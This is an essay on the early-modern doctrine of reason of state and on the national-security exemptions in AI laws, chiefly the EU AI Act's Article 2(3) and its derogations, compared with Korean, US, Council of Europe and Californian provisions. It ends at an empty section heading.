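# Reason of state and national-security exemptions from AI safety rules

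## What reason of state meant and what a security exemption does

Reason of state is the doctrine that preserving the state can justify acts that ordinary law or morality forbids. The phrase came into use in sixteenth-century Italy and spread across Europe in the seventeenth. Modern statutes rarely contain it, but the idea survives in national-security exemptions, which free an activity from a rule because the activity serves national security. Laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) contain several such exemptions. Governments also use security powers to control who may buy advanced chips and to direct the companies that build AI models.

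There are three competing views of these exemptions. The first lets the executive judge what security requires, a position that Cardinal Richelieu and the writer Gabriel Naudé defended in seventeenth-century France. The second accepts that governments need exceptional powers but keeps them within a constitution, so that other institutions can grant, review and end them. The third holds that ordinary law should bind the state in an emergency as it does at any other time. The first Italian texts on reason of state already contain most of the terms of this disagreement.

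### The doctrine from Guicciardini to Ammirato

In the early 1520s the Florentine statesman and historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote his *Dialogue on the Regime of Florence*, set in 1494, the year Pisa revolted against Florentine rule. Angela Ballone's 2014 review of Laurie Catteeuw's *Censures et raisons d'État* describes four members of the Florentine oligarchy discussing whether to murder their Pisan prisoners, who may revolt again if Florence frees them. One speaker, Bernardo, argues for killing them. He admits that he has perhaps not spoken as a Christian, but says he has spoken according to the *ragione e uso degli stati*, the reason and custom of states. *Ragione* could also mean a legal right, and Gianfranco Borrelli's *Reason of State. The Italian Art of Political Prudence* translates the phrase as the "right and practice of the states".

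Bernardo argues that all states, including the emperor's and the Church's, are violent in origin, except republics within their own territory. Anyone who followed strict conscience would therefore have to give up governing. He says a ruler should use compassion where it works and cruelty where nothing else will, and he considers the Pisans' hatred of Florence incurable. He adds that someone who rejects the killing but still urges Florence to retake Pisa is no better a Christian than someone who accepts it. He never calls the killing right. He thinks it fails one of the two standards that apply to it, but that people who govern have to follow the other.

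The churchman Giovanni Della Casa made the first well-known attack on the phrase, almost certainly in 1547, while asking Emperor Charles V to return Piacenza to Duke Ottavio Farnese, the emperor's own son-in-law. As Borrelli recounts, Della Casa denied that there could be two kinds of reason, a false one, ready to steal and do harm, that rulers entrusted with kingdoms, and an honest one that they had driven out to beg. He thought the word "reason" was a cover for fraud and violence. His complaint differs from Bernardo's admission because Bernardo thought the danger to Florence was real, whereas Della Casa suspected that the danger rulers cited was a pretext.

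Giovanni Botero, a former Jesuit who advised the Vatican body that censored books, gave reason of state its first full treatment in 1589. According to Ballone, he wrote partly because people at the courts of Europe talked about it so much, and he meant to answer its apologists with their own arguments. *The Reason of State, Book 1* defines a state as a stable rule over a people, and reason of state as knowledge of the means to found, preserve and extend that rule. It mainly concerns preservation. This definition does not mention breaking a law, and much of the book deals with taxes, armies, trade and the choice of officials.

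Botero adds a remark that brings his definition closer to the modern sense. People say that everything done for these ends is done for reasons of state, he observes, but they use the phrase more for "such actions as cannot be considered in the light of ordinary reason". The remark is missing from the first edition. Ferenc Hörcher (2016), in *The Renaissance of Political Realism in Early Modern Europe*, traces it to the edition of 1598, by which time other writers had taken up the subject. It would be a mistake to rely on it too heavily. Romain Descendre (2016), in his *Introduzione* to an Italian edition of the book, argues that Botero's concept is very far from the popular one, in which rulers invoke a higher interest to escape legal and ethical rules. Descendre reads Botero as describing the whole work of governing the kind of state then taking shape in Europe.

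Botero also sets limits on kings. He writes that the people must give their prince the powers he needs to maintain justice and defend them from their enemies, and that the prince should in return stay within those powers. He should not torment his subjects with unusual taxes out of proportion to their means, let greedy ministers collect even the ordinary taxes harshly, or waste the proceeds. Botero approves of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who told a minister with new ideas for raising money that a good shepherd shears his sheep and does not skin them. He also cites rulers who protected the courts from royal interference. The kings of Egypt made magistrates swear to disobey any royal command they knew to be unjust, and Philip the Handsome of France forbade judges to consider royal letters on matters of justice unless they thought the letters lawful.

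Religion set the broadest limit on reason of state. In his chapter on religion, Botero wants a council of conscience, made up of experts in theology and canon law, to examine every matter before it reaches the council of state. He compares a reason of state contrary to God's law to one altar raised against another.

These limits are real, but almost nobody can enforce them. The prince appoints the theologians, and the judges may ignore an unlawful letter because a king has told them to. Botero warns that overtaxed subjects will emigrate, rebel or go over to the enemy, but this warning gives them no right to resist. Elsewhere he praises Christianity for teaching people to obey even bad princes, and he allows disobedience only when a command breaks natural or divine law and subjects have tried everything else. Luigi Firpo, a modern historian of Botero's work, saw a further weakness. Botero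 wanted to put morality above politics, but he recommended it by arguing that only upright and pious princes rule successfully, which makes morality a means of keeping power.

Scipione Ammirato, a historian in the service of the Medici, gave the definition most familiar to lawyers. In his 1594 discourses on the Roman historian Tacitus, he called reason of state, in Borrelli's translation, "the infringement of ordinary principles on account of the public good", or on account of some greater and more universal law. He thought it must be lawful for a sovereign to change, remove and restore civil laws as events require, but not to alter God's law. Ammirato thus treated reason of state as a permitted breach of ordinary principles, whereas Botero had treated it as a body of political skill.

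Ammirato's definition already has the form of a derogation, the legal term for a permitted departure from a rule that still applies. It contains a rule, a departure from it and a public ground for departing. Modern derogations usually add three parts: conditions the government must meet, someone to approve the departure, and a date on which it ends.

Historians disagree about how far Ammirato's idea was a legal one. Michel Senellart (2003), in *Les méditations militaires de Scipione Ammirato*, objects to reducing it to a legal principle in which each law gives way to the one above it. He contends that Ammirato was arguing against the jurists and took his lessons from history and war. Ammirato's examples support this reading. In a famine that ordinary discipline cannot relieve, he lets the prince requisition the grain of the rich and, as a last resort, sell the churches' silver. He reasoned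 in the same way about the Ottoman Empire, which he feared could conquer Italy within a century. Senellart points out that famine is an accident, whereas the Turkish threat was permanent. An extraordinary measure against a permanent threat, unlike one against a famine, has no natural end and continues unless somebody sets a limit.

Later writers presented reason of state less as breaking the law and more as applying it. In his 1623 treatise, Federico Bonaventura denied that it goes against the law. Borrelli reports that Bonaventura placed it above the law, as a means of interpreting the law and, where necessary, enlarging it. This doctrine suits a government better than Ammirato's and is harder to check, because an official who only interprets a rule never has to admit to departing from it.

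### The forms an exemption can take

A legislature can accommodate national security in several ways, and which one it chooses matters as much as whether it does so at all. The table lists the main forms, each with an example from AI policy.

| Form | What it does | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | The law never applies to the activity, so nobody has to justify a departure from it. | Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. |
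| Derogation | The rule still applies, but the law permits a departure from it, usually with conditions, a time limit and someone to approve it. | The same Act lets a national authority admit a high-risk system before its safety assessment is complete, for a limited period and for exceptional reasons such as public security. |
| Waiver | A named official releases one project or use from a rule. | A White House framework of October 2024 allowed an agency's chief AI officer to waive a minimum safeguard for a particular national-security use. |
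| Permission to withhold information | The duty stands, but the party under it may keep some facts from the public. | California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect national security. |
| Compelling power | The government makes private parties act, or penalises them. | In 2023 the Biden administration invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report on the training of their largest models. |

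The first four forms relax a rule, and they differ mainly in the record they leave. A derogation normally leaves a request and a decision that somebody can read later. A waiver leaves at least a signature. A scope exclusion may leave no record, because an agency whose system falls outside the law has nothing to file under it. A court or parliament that wants to question the system must use some other law. Permission to withhold seems milder because the developer must still meet the full duty, but outsiders lose some of the evidence they need to check whether it has.

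A power to compel puts a burden on someone else, whereas an exemption frees the state from a rule. Both rest on the same justification, and in Ammirato's famine the same prince suspends the ordinary rules of property and takes the grain. A modern government may hold both kinds of power over one AI model. It could exempt its own use of the model from a safety law and order the company that built the model to hand over information about it.

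The boundaries are harder to draw for AI than they were for grain, because most general models are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military or intelligence uses. The same model may answer letters for a bank and sort intercepted messages for a spy agency, so an exemption written for one use has to specify what happens to the other.

### Five questions

An advocate of executive judgement has little reason to object to a scope exclusion. Someone who wants emergency powers kept within a constitution will usually prefer a derogation that requires approval and has an end date, and an opponent of all exemptions will want neither. The legal form only partly determines an exemption's effect, because a strict derogation can become a formality if nobody examines the grounds for it, and a broad power can do little harm if a court or legislature watches it closely. The three views differ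 on five practical points.

1. Who decides what counts as security? In Catteeuw's reading of the French jurist Jean Bodin, as Ballone summarises it, necessity makes its own law and the monarch assesses for himself whether necessity has arisen. Some modern provisions come close to this. A self-judging clause makes the party that invokes it the only judge of whether its conditions are met. The alternatives are to define security in the statute, or to give another body a say in what the word covers.

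2. Do courts test the evidence? Judges may practise deference, which means accepting the executive's judgement without deciding the matter afresh. The usual argument for it is that officials know more about threats and can act faster. Judges may instead ask to see the facts and apply a test of proportionality: whether the measure suits its aim, goes no further than it needs to and costs less than it gains. Philip the Handsome's instruction to his judges assumed that they could recognise an unlawful royal letter when they saw one. It did not say what they should do if the king refused to show them his reasons.

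3. Does the power keep to its purpose? Botero's people grant their prince power for justice and defence. A government with a security power over AI companies or chips may find it useful for winning a trade dispute or punishing a critic, and the text of the power may not stop it. Della Casa's suspicion of pretext belongs here, and it is difficult to prove, because the stated reason and the real one can both be present in the same decision.

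4. Does the power end? A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. That suits a famine. It suits a lasting rivalry between states less well, since the danger will probably still be there on the renewal date and the easiest vote is to continue.

5. Can anyone oversee the secret uses? Ammirato linked reason of state to what Tacitus called the secrets of rule, which he took to be hidden laws or privileges that keep a government safe. Some secrecy is hard to avoid in intelligence and military work, so the practical choice is between oversight by people with access to the secrets, such as inspectors, legislative committees or judges in closed session, and no outside oversight at all. An overseer who has never heard of a use cannot ask any of the other four questions about it.

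## What AI safety laws exempt for national security

AI laws usually exempt national security through a scope exclusion, the form of exemption that puts the fewest duties on the government relying on it. The best-documented example is in the European Union's AI Act, which also contains two derogations for urgent public-security needs. South Korea, the United States and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, have written their own exclusions. California and New York instead let AI developers withhold some information from the public.

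### The wording of Article 2(3)

The exclusion in *Article 2* of the EU AI Act has three parts. The first preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. The second exempts AI systems to the extent that they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national ...". The third exempts systems that are not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes. A European intelligence service would rely on the third part if it bought analysis from a contractor running its software abroad.

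The phrase "where and in so far" ties the exclusion to an activity, so the Act can apply to a system when a hospital uses it but not when an army does. "With or without modification" extends the exclusion to ordinary commercial software. "Regardless of the type of entity" extends it to private contractors, and also means that an agency's name does not determine whether it is exempt. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the purpose of the activity is decisive, so an intelligence service that used a tool for something other than security would presumably have to comply with the Act.

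Article 2(3) does not define any of the three purposes. For national security, the Commission's non-binding guidelines adopt a description by the EU's Court of Justice that centres on serious threats to the structures of the state, such as terrorism. The article also does not require an agency to show that its use of AI is necessary, seek approval or notify a regulator, and the exclusion has no expiry date.

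The main limit on the exemption is the word "exclusively". *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but is not binding, explains how this limit works. Its first sentence omits the word, but the rest covers mixed use. If somebody uses a security system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies and the new user should ensure the system complies. A company that markets a system for both security and civilian purposes must comply from the start. The Act still doesn't apply when an intelligence service buys such a system and uses it for security, or when an army adapts a civilian product for that purpose.

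"Exclusively" thus applies separately to each sale and each use. A company cannot escape the Act by also selling to a defence ministry, and an intelligence service does not become subject to it by buying a product that shops also use. Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that security agencies may lack the money and skill to develop such systems without industry. She expects suppliers who serve both markets to need two versions, one compliant and one not, although they could sell the compliant version to everyone. She doubts that a product only for security customers would be profitable. If she is right, the exclusion will free agencies from duties more often than it frees their suppliers.

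### Whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models

Article 2(3) refers only to "AI systems". The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the recital that distinguishes the two, which says that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and become systems only with further components, such as a user interface. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities, which places it in the category of models with systemic risk. If the exclusion covers only systems, the developer of such a model would keep its duties even if every system built on the model went to the armed forces.

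Two neighbouring paragraphs support this literal reading. The exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release both mention "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters may have left models out of Article 2(3) on purpose. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote other paragraphs of Article 2 but left Article 2(3) unchanged.

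A government could argue on two grounds that the EU's duties on AI models do not apply to its own model. First, the opening part of Article 2(3) is not limited to systems, so a state that commissioned a model for its intelligence service could argue that EU rules on testing and documenting it would interfere with the state's powers over national security. Second, the duties fall on providers who place models on the market, which means supplying them in the course of a commercial activity. They would probably not apply to a ministry that trained a model for itself and never supplied it to anyone.

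The question has little practical effect for most models, because a developer that offers the same model to banks and ministries must meet the duties for its civilian release under any reading. It is uncertain whether the duties apply to a model that a company trains only for a defence customer. The literal text supports applying them, but the clause on national powers supports an exclusion, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

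### The Act's two derogations

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems normally need a safety check called a conformity assessment before anyone may sell or use them. *Article 46* lets a national market surveillance authority admit a particular system before the assessment is complete. The authority must have a reasoned request and an exceptional reason, which can be public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The permission is valid only in that country and only while the assessment continues.

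In urgent cases, the police or civil protection authorities may start using the system first and ask for permission during use or soon after. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it at once and discard everything the system produced. If it agrees, it must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. The Commission decides any dispute, and the national authority must withdraw a permission that the Commission considers unjustified.

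Article 46 lets the authority permit a high-risk system before its assessment is finished, but only if the authority concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. It is unclear how the authority can conclude this without a finished assessment, and in a real emergency it will probably have to rely on the developer's own documents. The duty to inform other governments also excludes the police's "sensitive operational data". *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by the London civil-liberties organisation Statewatch, objects that the Act defines this phrase using another term, "operational data", which it does not define. It is also unclear who decides what is sensitive.

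The second derogation, in Article 5, concerns live facial recognition and similar techniques, which the Act calls real-time remote biometric identification. In the text that the Council of the EU adopted, remote identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Unlocking a phone does not count. The Act prohibits the police from doing this live in public places, with exceptions for three purposes:

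- finding missing people and the victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack that is a genuine and present or foreseeable threat;
- locating or identifying people whom the police suspect of certain listed offences.

Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law permitting them, and that law may be stricter than the Act. They must limit each operation in time, place and the people it targets. According to *Article 5 prohibited AI practices*, they must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case they may begin without authorisation, but Statewatch notes that they must request it within 24 hours and, if they do not get it,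 stop and delete the results. They must also notify the supervisory authority of each use.

Terrorism can fall under either the Act's derogation for police or its exclusion for national security. It is one of the grounds on which Article 5 lets the police search crowds, and it is also the Court of Justice's leading example of a threat to national security. Under the Act, police looking for a bomber need a judge's authorisation, while an intelligence service looking for the same bomber needs none unless national law requires it.

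Little evidence exists yet on how well the Article 5 conditions work. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. A year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement.

### An intelligence system lent to the police

Suppose a company builds a facial recognition system for a country's domestic intelligence service, its only customer. Because the system is supplied exclusively for national security, the Act does not require the company to assess, document or register it. The service connects the system to the cameras in a railway station to follow suspected foreign agents. The Commission gives almost this example in its guidelines and treats the use as excluded from the Act, even when a private operator runs the system on the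 service's instructions.

The police then borrow the system for a weekend to look for a murder suspect. Under recital 24, even a temporary loan brings the system within the Act, and the Commission says the new user must verify compliance before starting. Because the police are identifying people live in a public place, they need everything Article 5 requires, including a national law that covers the offence and a judge's authorisation. Article 5 does not allow this kind of search for a shoplifter, even with authorisation.

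The system itself is a harder problem. Nobody has assessed it for police work because nobody was required to, and the intelligence service may refuse to reveal how it was trained or how often it misidentifies people. If the police change the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the Act can also treat them as its provider, and they might then take on duties that normally belong to the company. Article 46 could give them more time, but the authority would still have to conclude that the system met the requirements.

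Which rules apply also depends on the date of the loan. The 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for biometric and other listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Police who borrowed the system in December 2026 would have to satisfy Article 5, but the technical requirements would not yet apply, so an Article 46 derogation would have little effect.

The police might avoid the loan by asking the intelligence service to run the search and pass on a name. The Act should cover that search too, because its definition of law enforcement includes work that others do on the police's behalf. But the Act would not cover the search if the service had looked for the same person for its own security reasons and shared the result afterwards. The two searches could look identical on the service's computers and differ only in their recorded purpose, which an outside regulator may have no right to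 see.

The police could also claim that their own search served national security. Statewatch reads the Act as exempting police use of AI on that ground, though it adds that the position may be more complicated in practice. It also quotes journalists who fear that governments will use the exemption against climate demonstrations. The Commission says the Act applies whenever the police use AI to prevent or investigate crime or to protect public security, which leaves the police less room to claim the exemption than the journalists fear.

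### How governments widened the clause

The Commission's original proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The first change came in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. Slovenia, then chairing the Council, circulated a compromise text that added national security, according to a briefing on the draft by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022). The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, according to European Sources Online, and the two reached an informal agreement in December 2023. Vogiatzoglou dates the present clause to the final stage of those talks. By then it also covered defence, and it applied to contractors as well as public agencies.

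She reads the phrase "regardless of the type of entity" as a deliberate response by governments to a Court of Justice judgment they disliked. In 2020 the Court limited the national-security exemption to the state's own activities and kept duties that states impose on private companies within EU law. In 2021, while negotiating a proposed ePrivacy Regulation, governments responded with an exclusion that covered both public and private bodies. The AI Act repeats that text almost word for word.

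The police ran a separate campaign. European police chiefs publicly called for exemptions in May 2022, and the European Clearing Board, a less visible group of senior officers, lobbied governments directly. According to a document Statewatch obtained, the group secured important changes to the Council's position on remote biometrics, the classification of systems and the duty to publish which systems the police use. These changes concern the Act's rules for police, not Article 2(3). Statewatch also says the French authorities played a leading part in weakening the Act's safeguards.

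Recital 24 gives the official reasons for the exclusion. One is that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaty. Another is that, according to the recital, public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The recital also refers to the national rules that govern security services.

A further reason for the exemption is the "specific nature and operational needs" of national-security work. The recital gives no examples, but secrecy is the obvious one. A foreign intelligence service could learn a lot from a public register of what a rival's systems can recognise. The Act already addresses this problem, however, for police and migration authorities, who register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see. Secrecy is therefore a better argument for a closed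 register and inspectors with security clearance than for having no register at all.

The argument from competence is stronger, but it shows only that national governments should write the rules rather than the EU, not that they have done so.

### The critics' case

*When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, ECNL, 2026) argues that a government can avoid the Act's impact assessments, and even its prohibitions, by classifying a system as a national-security tool. Its clearest evidence is BOSCO, a Spanish program that decides who receives help with electricity bills. When the campaign group Civio asked for its source code in 2018, the government refused on national-security grounds. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that justification in 2025 and ordered the government to provide access. The government of Serbia, which is not an EU member, gave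 the same reason for refusing to show an equality regulator the algorithm behind its social benefits.

Neither government relied on Article 2(3), and both programs are older than the Act. But the cases show how readily officials will cite national security for software that distributes welfare. Civio won because it had a claim to access, which the government had to defeat. A claimant could not base such a claim on the AI Act if the system were excluded from it.

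ECNL also points to Hungary, which made it a crime to take part in Pride events and used facial recognition against protesters. With two other organisations, ECNL has urged the Commission to bring proceedings for a breach of Article 5. Hungary has not invoked national security, but ECNL is concerned that it easily could. ECNL wants courts to apply conditions from the Court of Justice's rulings on data retention: authorisation by a judge, a time limit, and proof that the threat is genuine and either present or foreseeable. These conditions would turn the exclusion into something close to a derogation. ECNL acknowledges that the rulings concern electronic communications and may not extend to AI.

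Vogiatzoglou objects that the clause arguably contradicts the Court's case law, which would prevail over the Act. She also warns that governments may stretch national security to cover border management. But she thinks other laws still bind security agencies when the exclusion applies. If an excluded system uses personal data that a private company first collected, EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply. The European Convention on Human Rights binds every member state in any case. These laws give individuals some protection, but they do not replace the testing and documentation that the AI Act requires.

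Much of Statewatch's broader complaint concerns gaps inside the Act. It objects to the secret part of the register, the lack of protection for visa applicants outside the EU, and the long transition period for the EU's migration and policing databases. It also criticises Article 2(4), which exempts foreign authorities and international organisations that cooperate with European police, provided they offer "adequate safeguards". Interpol is building an analysis platform called INSIGHT that falls under this provision, and Statewatch argues that European forces could use the platform's results even if the processing would break the Act's rules. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition coordinated by the European Digital Rights (EDRi) network, had wanted a complete ban on biometric mass surveillance.

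Statewatch says openly that it regards these developments as largely negative, which may color its account. The account is still relevant to judging Article 2(3), because it suggests that bringing intelligence services under the police rules would add less oversight than the contrast between exclusion and derogation implies.

### Exemptions outside the EU

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that states outside Europe may also join, treats national security differently from national defence. Under Article 3(2), a state may choose whether to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights obligations, and the state's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) places national defence outside the treaty, with no such understanding attached.

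Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is broader than the EU AI Act's exemption in one respect, because it covers activities related to national security even if they don't serve it exclusively. Vogiatzoglou finds the convention's exemption hard to justify, since the European Convention on Human Rights has no equivalent. The article's reference to human rights law partly answers her objection, but it restates obligations states already have and creates no new body to check compliance.

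Article 4(2) of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI that serves only national defence or national security, but only where a presidential decree specifies it. The first "only" limits the exclusion much as "exclusively" limits the EU's. The decree requirement matters because, although the executive still decides what to exclude, it has to write the categories down where people can read and criticise them.

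The US Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's office, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern how federal agencies use AI. The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Congress has defined that term by what a system is used for, including intelligence, military command and weapons. Routine administrative software such as payroll does not qualify merely because it supports a military or intelligence mission. This definition gives outsiders a firmer test than the EU Act, which does not define its exempt purposes, but the agency applies it to systems that outsiders may never see. A separate presidential memorandum of October 2024 addressed AI in national security systems.

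California's SB 53 has no exclusion for security agencies because its duties fall on companies. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Large developers of such models must publish safety documents, but may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act also lets developers redact the safety documents they publish.

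In California, a private company is the first to judge what national security requires. It may know less about threats than the government, and it has commercial reasons to publish less. Its duty to explain each redaction and keep the original partly offsets this, because an investigator can later compare the two versions.

| Provision | Type | Who invokes it | Conditions | Review | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
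| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Scope exclusion | The agency or its contractor, without notice | Exclusively military, defence or national-security purpose | None built in | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Derogation | Anyone with a justified request; police and civil protection in urgent cases | Exceptional reasons; system meets the high-risk requirements | National authority; then 15 days for objections, with the Commission deciding disputes | When the assessment is complete |
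| EU AI Act, Article 5 (live recognition) | Derogation | Police | National law, permitted purpose, rights assessment, registration | Court or independent authority, beforehand or on a request within 24 hours | Time limit on each use |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | Optional exclusion | The state | Respect for international law and democratic institutions | None built in | None |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4) | Scope exclusion | The state | Matter relates to national defence | None built in | None |
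| Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 4(2) | Scope exclusion | The agency, within a presidential decree | Only defence or national-security purposes | None built in | None |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Scope exclusion | The agency | AI is part of a national security system | Left to separate rules | None |
| California's SB 53 | Permission to withhold | The developer | Redaction is necessary; developer explains it and keeps the original | None beforehand; the state can enforce the law later | None |
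| New York's RAISE Act | Permission to withhold | The developer | Redaction rests on a ground in the Act | None beforehand; the state can enforce the law later | None |

Only the two EU derogations combine outside approval with an end date.

### The rules that replace them

An exclusion from an AI law does less harm if another set of rules takes over, as the EU's governments say it does. The study by Schwab and colleagues is the widest recent survey of rules on general-purpose AI outside the United States and China, the two countries that lead its development. It covers primary legal texts from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Korea, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom, up to the end of July 2026.

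The researchers also left out every instrument on defence or national security. Their stated reasons are that exclusions comparable to the EU's recur across the sample and that the rules governing AI in these fields are frequently unpublished. A count would have been incomplete, because a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. The researchers do not say how many of the twenty have such an exclusion.

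Only 22 percent of the provisions in the study are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. In most of these places, an exemption would therefore free an intelligence service from few binding duties on general-purpose AI. Exemptions matter more in the EU, where the civilian duties are stronger. EU governments say that national rules fill the gap, but outsiders can check this only in countries that publish those rules.

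## The case for leaving the judgement to the executive

Defenders of executive judgement hold that a state meets its worst dangers without warning, that the government knows more about those dangers than anyone else, and that delay can do more harm than error. They conclude that somebody must be free to act first and explain later, or in some cases never. They would therefore not see an unpublished rule, or an exclusion that nobody has to justify, as a defect. Two seventeenth-century Frenchmen, a librarian and a chief minister, stated this view with unusual frankness, and modern lawyers have adapted it to constitutional governments.

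### Naudé's coup d'état

Gabriel Naudé worked for Cardinal Bagni, a papal diplomat, and wrote his book on politics at the cardinal's request. The title page gives Rome, 1639. According to *Gabriel Naudé* (2010), a study of his debt to Machiavelli, the place is almost certainly false and the book may have been printed somewhat later. Naudé claimed to have printed only twelve copies, but scholars think there were about a hundred.

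In Naudé's time, "coup d'état" meant a sudden blow struck by the government, not the overthrow of one. His *Considerations politiques sur les coups d'estat* defines it as a bold and extraordinary act that a prince is forced to take when affairs are almost desperate. The prince acts against the common law, follows no form of justice, and risks a private interest for the public good. Naudé finds Botero's definition of reason of state too broad and prefers one that, like Ammirato's, requires a breach of ordinary law.

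Naudé distinguishes coups from maxims of state, which also break the common law. With a maxim, the government publishes its reasons and completes the legal forms before it acts. With a coup, it acts without warning, and "the execution precedes the sentence". Naudé therefore classes the beheading of Marshal Biron under Henry IV as a maxim, because judges had tried him first. The killing of Concino Concini, the queen mother's favourite, on the orders of the young Louis XIII in 1617 was a coup, because the trial came afterwards. Naudé considers the two deaths equally legitimate. He uses the order of trial and punishment only to classify an act, not to decide whether it was just.

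He compares coups to dangerous medicines, which a good doctor prescribes only with precautions, and he sets five conditions:

1. The prince acts in defence, to preserve the state and not to enlarge it.
2. Necessity requires the act, or an evident and important public benefit does.
3. The prince moves slowly and does such things rarely, because frequent use leads to injustice.
4. He chooses the gentlest means available and proceeds "as a judge, and not as a party".
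5. He acts with regret, like a father who has his child's limb cut off to save the child's life, and only after looking for every way to avoid it.

The second and fourth conditions resemble the modern tests of necessity and proportionality, and Naudé does apply them. He thinks Concini's punishment would have been no less just if nobody had dragged his body through the streets and torn it apart. But nobody outside the prince's circle checks whether he has met the conditions. Naudé approves of consulting a few trusted people, as Julius Caesar did with two confidants and Sparta with twelve chosen citizens, but he rejects putting such matters to the public or a large assembly. He argues that Charles IX could hardly have debated the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572, in which Catholics killed thousands of Protestants, with all the judges of his high court. Naudé defends the massacre as just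 and complains that the killers left the work half done. If his conditions allow a massacre on that scale, they will not restrain a prince who wants to believe he has met them.

Naudé admits that even a coup undertaken for the public, and as fairly as such things permit, always involves some kind of injustice. Bernardo had admitted much the same about the Pisan prisoners.

### Richelieu on proof, and the trial of Marillac

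Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister of France from 1624 to 1642, addressed the narrower question of how much proof a government needs before it acts against a suspected plotter. His answer is in a book of advice to Louis XIII, first printed in 1688. Voltaire thought the book was a forgery, but most historians now accept it as the work of Richelieu and his assistants.

In *Maximes d'Etat, ou Testament politique*, Richelieu accepts that ordinary justice requires authentic proof. But he argues that crimes against the state are different, because conspirators are so cunning and secretive that clear evidence usually appears only once the plot has succeeded and it is too late for a remedy. He concludes that in such cases "pressing conjectures" must sometimes count as proof, and the government must sometimes act first and establish the facts afterwards.

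The argument is that if the government wrongly waits, the whole state suffers and may not recover, whereas wrongly acting harms one person, and Richelieu says that a private interest does not compare with the public's. He also admits that his maxim is dangerous and could lead to tyranny, so he allows the government to banish or imprison a suspect on conjecture alone, which he calls "innocent" remedies, but not to go to extremes. The nineteenth-century historian Jacob Burckhardt missed this limit when he summarised Richelieu's system as one in which the mere probability of guilt was enough for political crimes and the high courts knew nothing about affairs of state.

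Richelieu believed that severity saved lives in the long run. He reports that when the Duke of Montmorency was executed in 1632 for leading a rebellion, a Spanish cardinal blamed the death on the clemency of earlier kings, which had taught the nobility to expect forgiveness. History Weblog's *Richelieu Breaks the French Nobles* (2017), an admirer's account, puts the number of men killed in duels at four thousand in the eighteen years before Richelieu took office, none or almost none while he governed, and nearly a thousand in the ten years after his death. These figures are weak evidence that his harshness was the cause, because the account gives no source for them and the periods differed in other ways.

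The trial of Louis de Marillac shows how the doctrine worked in practice. In November 1630 the king's mother, Marie de' Medici, demanded that he dismiss Richelieu. For a day the court believed she had won, but the king kept his minister. Her allies included Michel de Marillac, who headed the justice system as keeper of the seals, and his half-brother Louis, a marshal of France. Around 10 November the king had ordered another marshal to give Louis command of an entire army. By the end of the month Louis was under arrest, and Michel had lost his office and his freedom.

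The crown had the marshal tried by a special commission instead of the Parlement of Paris, the ordinary high court. The commission's members included the Marquess of Châteauneuf, who had just taken over Michel's post. It finished its work at Richelieu's country house in Rueil and condemned Marillac to death for embezzling army money and supplies. He protested that the whole case concerned hay and straw and would not justify whipping a servant. He was beheaded on 10 May 1632.

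Marillac's case does not exactly follow the *Testament*, which rules out the death penalty on conjecture alone. The judges sentenced him to death after hearing evidence of embezzlement, an ordinary crime that many commanders of the time committed. The real suspicion was that he would support the queen mother against Richelieu, but nobody had to prove that because the embezzlement charge was enough to execute him. A government that can choose the judges and the charge has little need to punish openly on suspicion.

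### Schmitt, Posner and Vermeule

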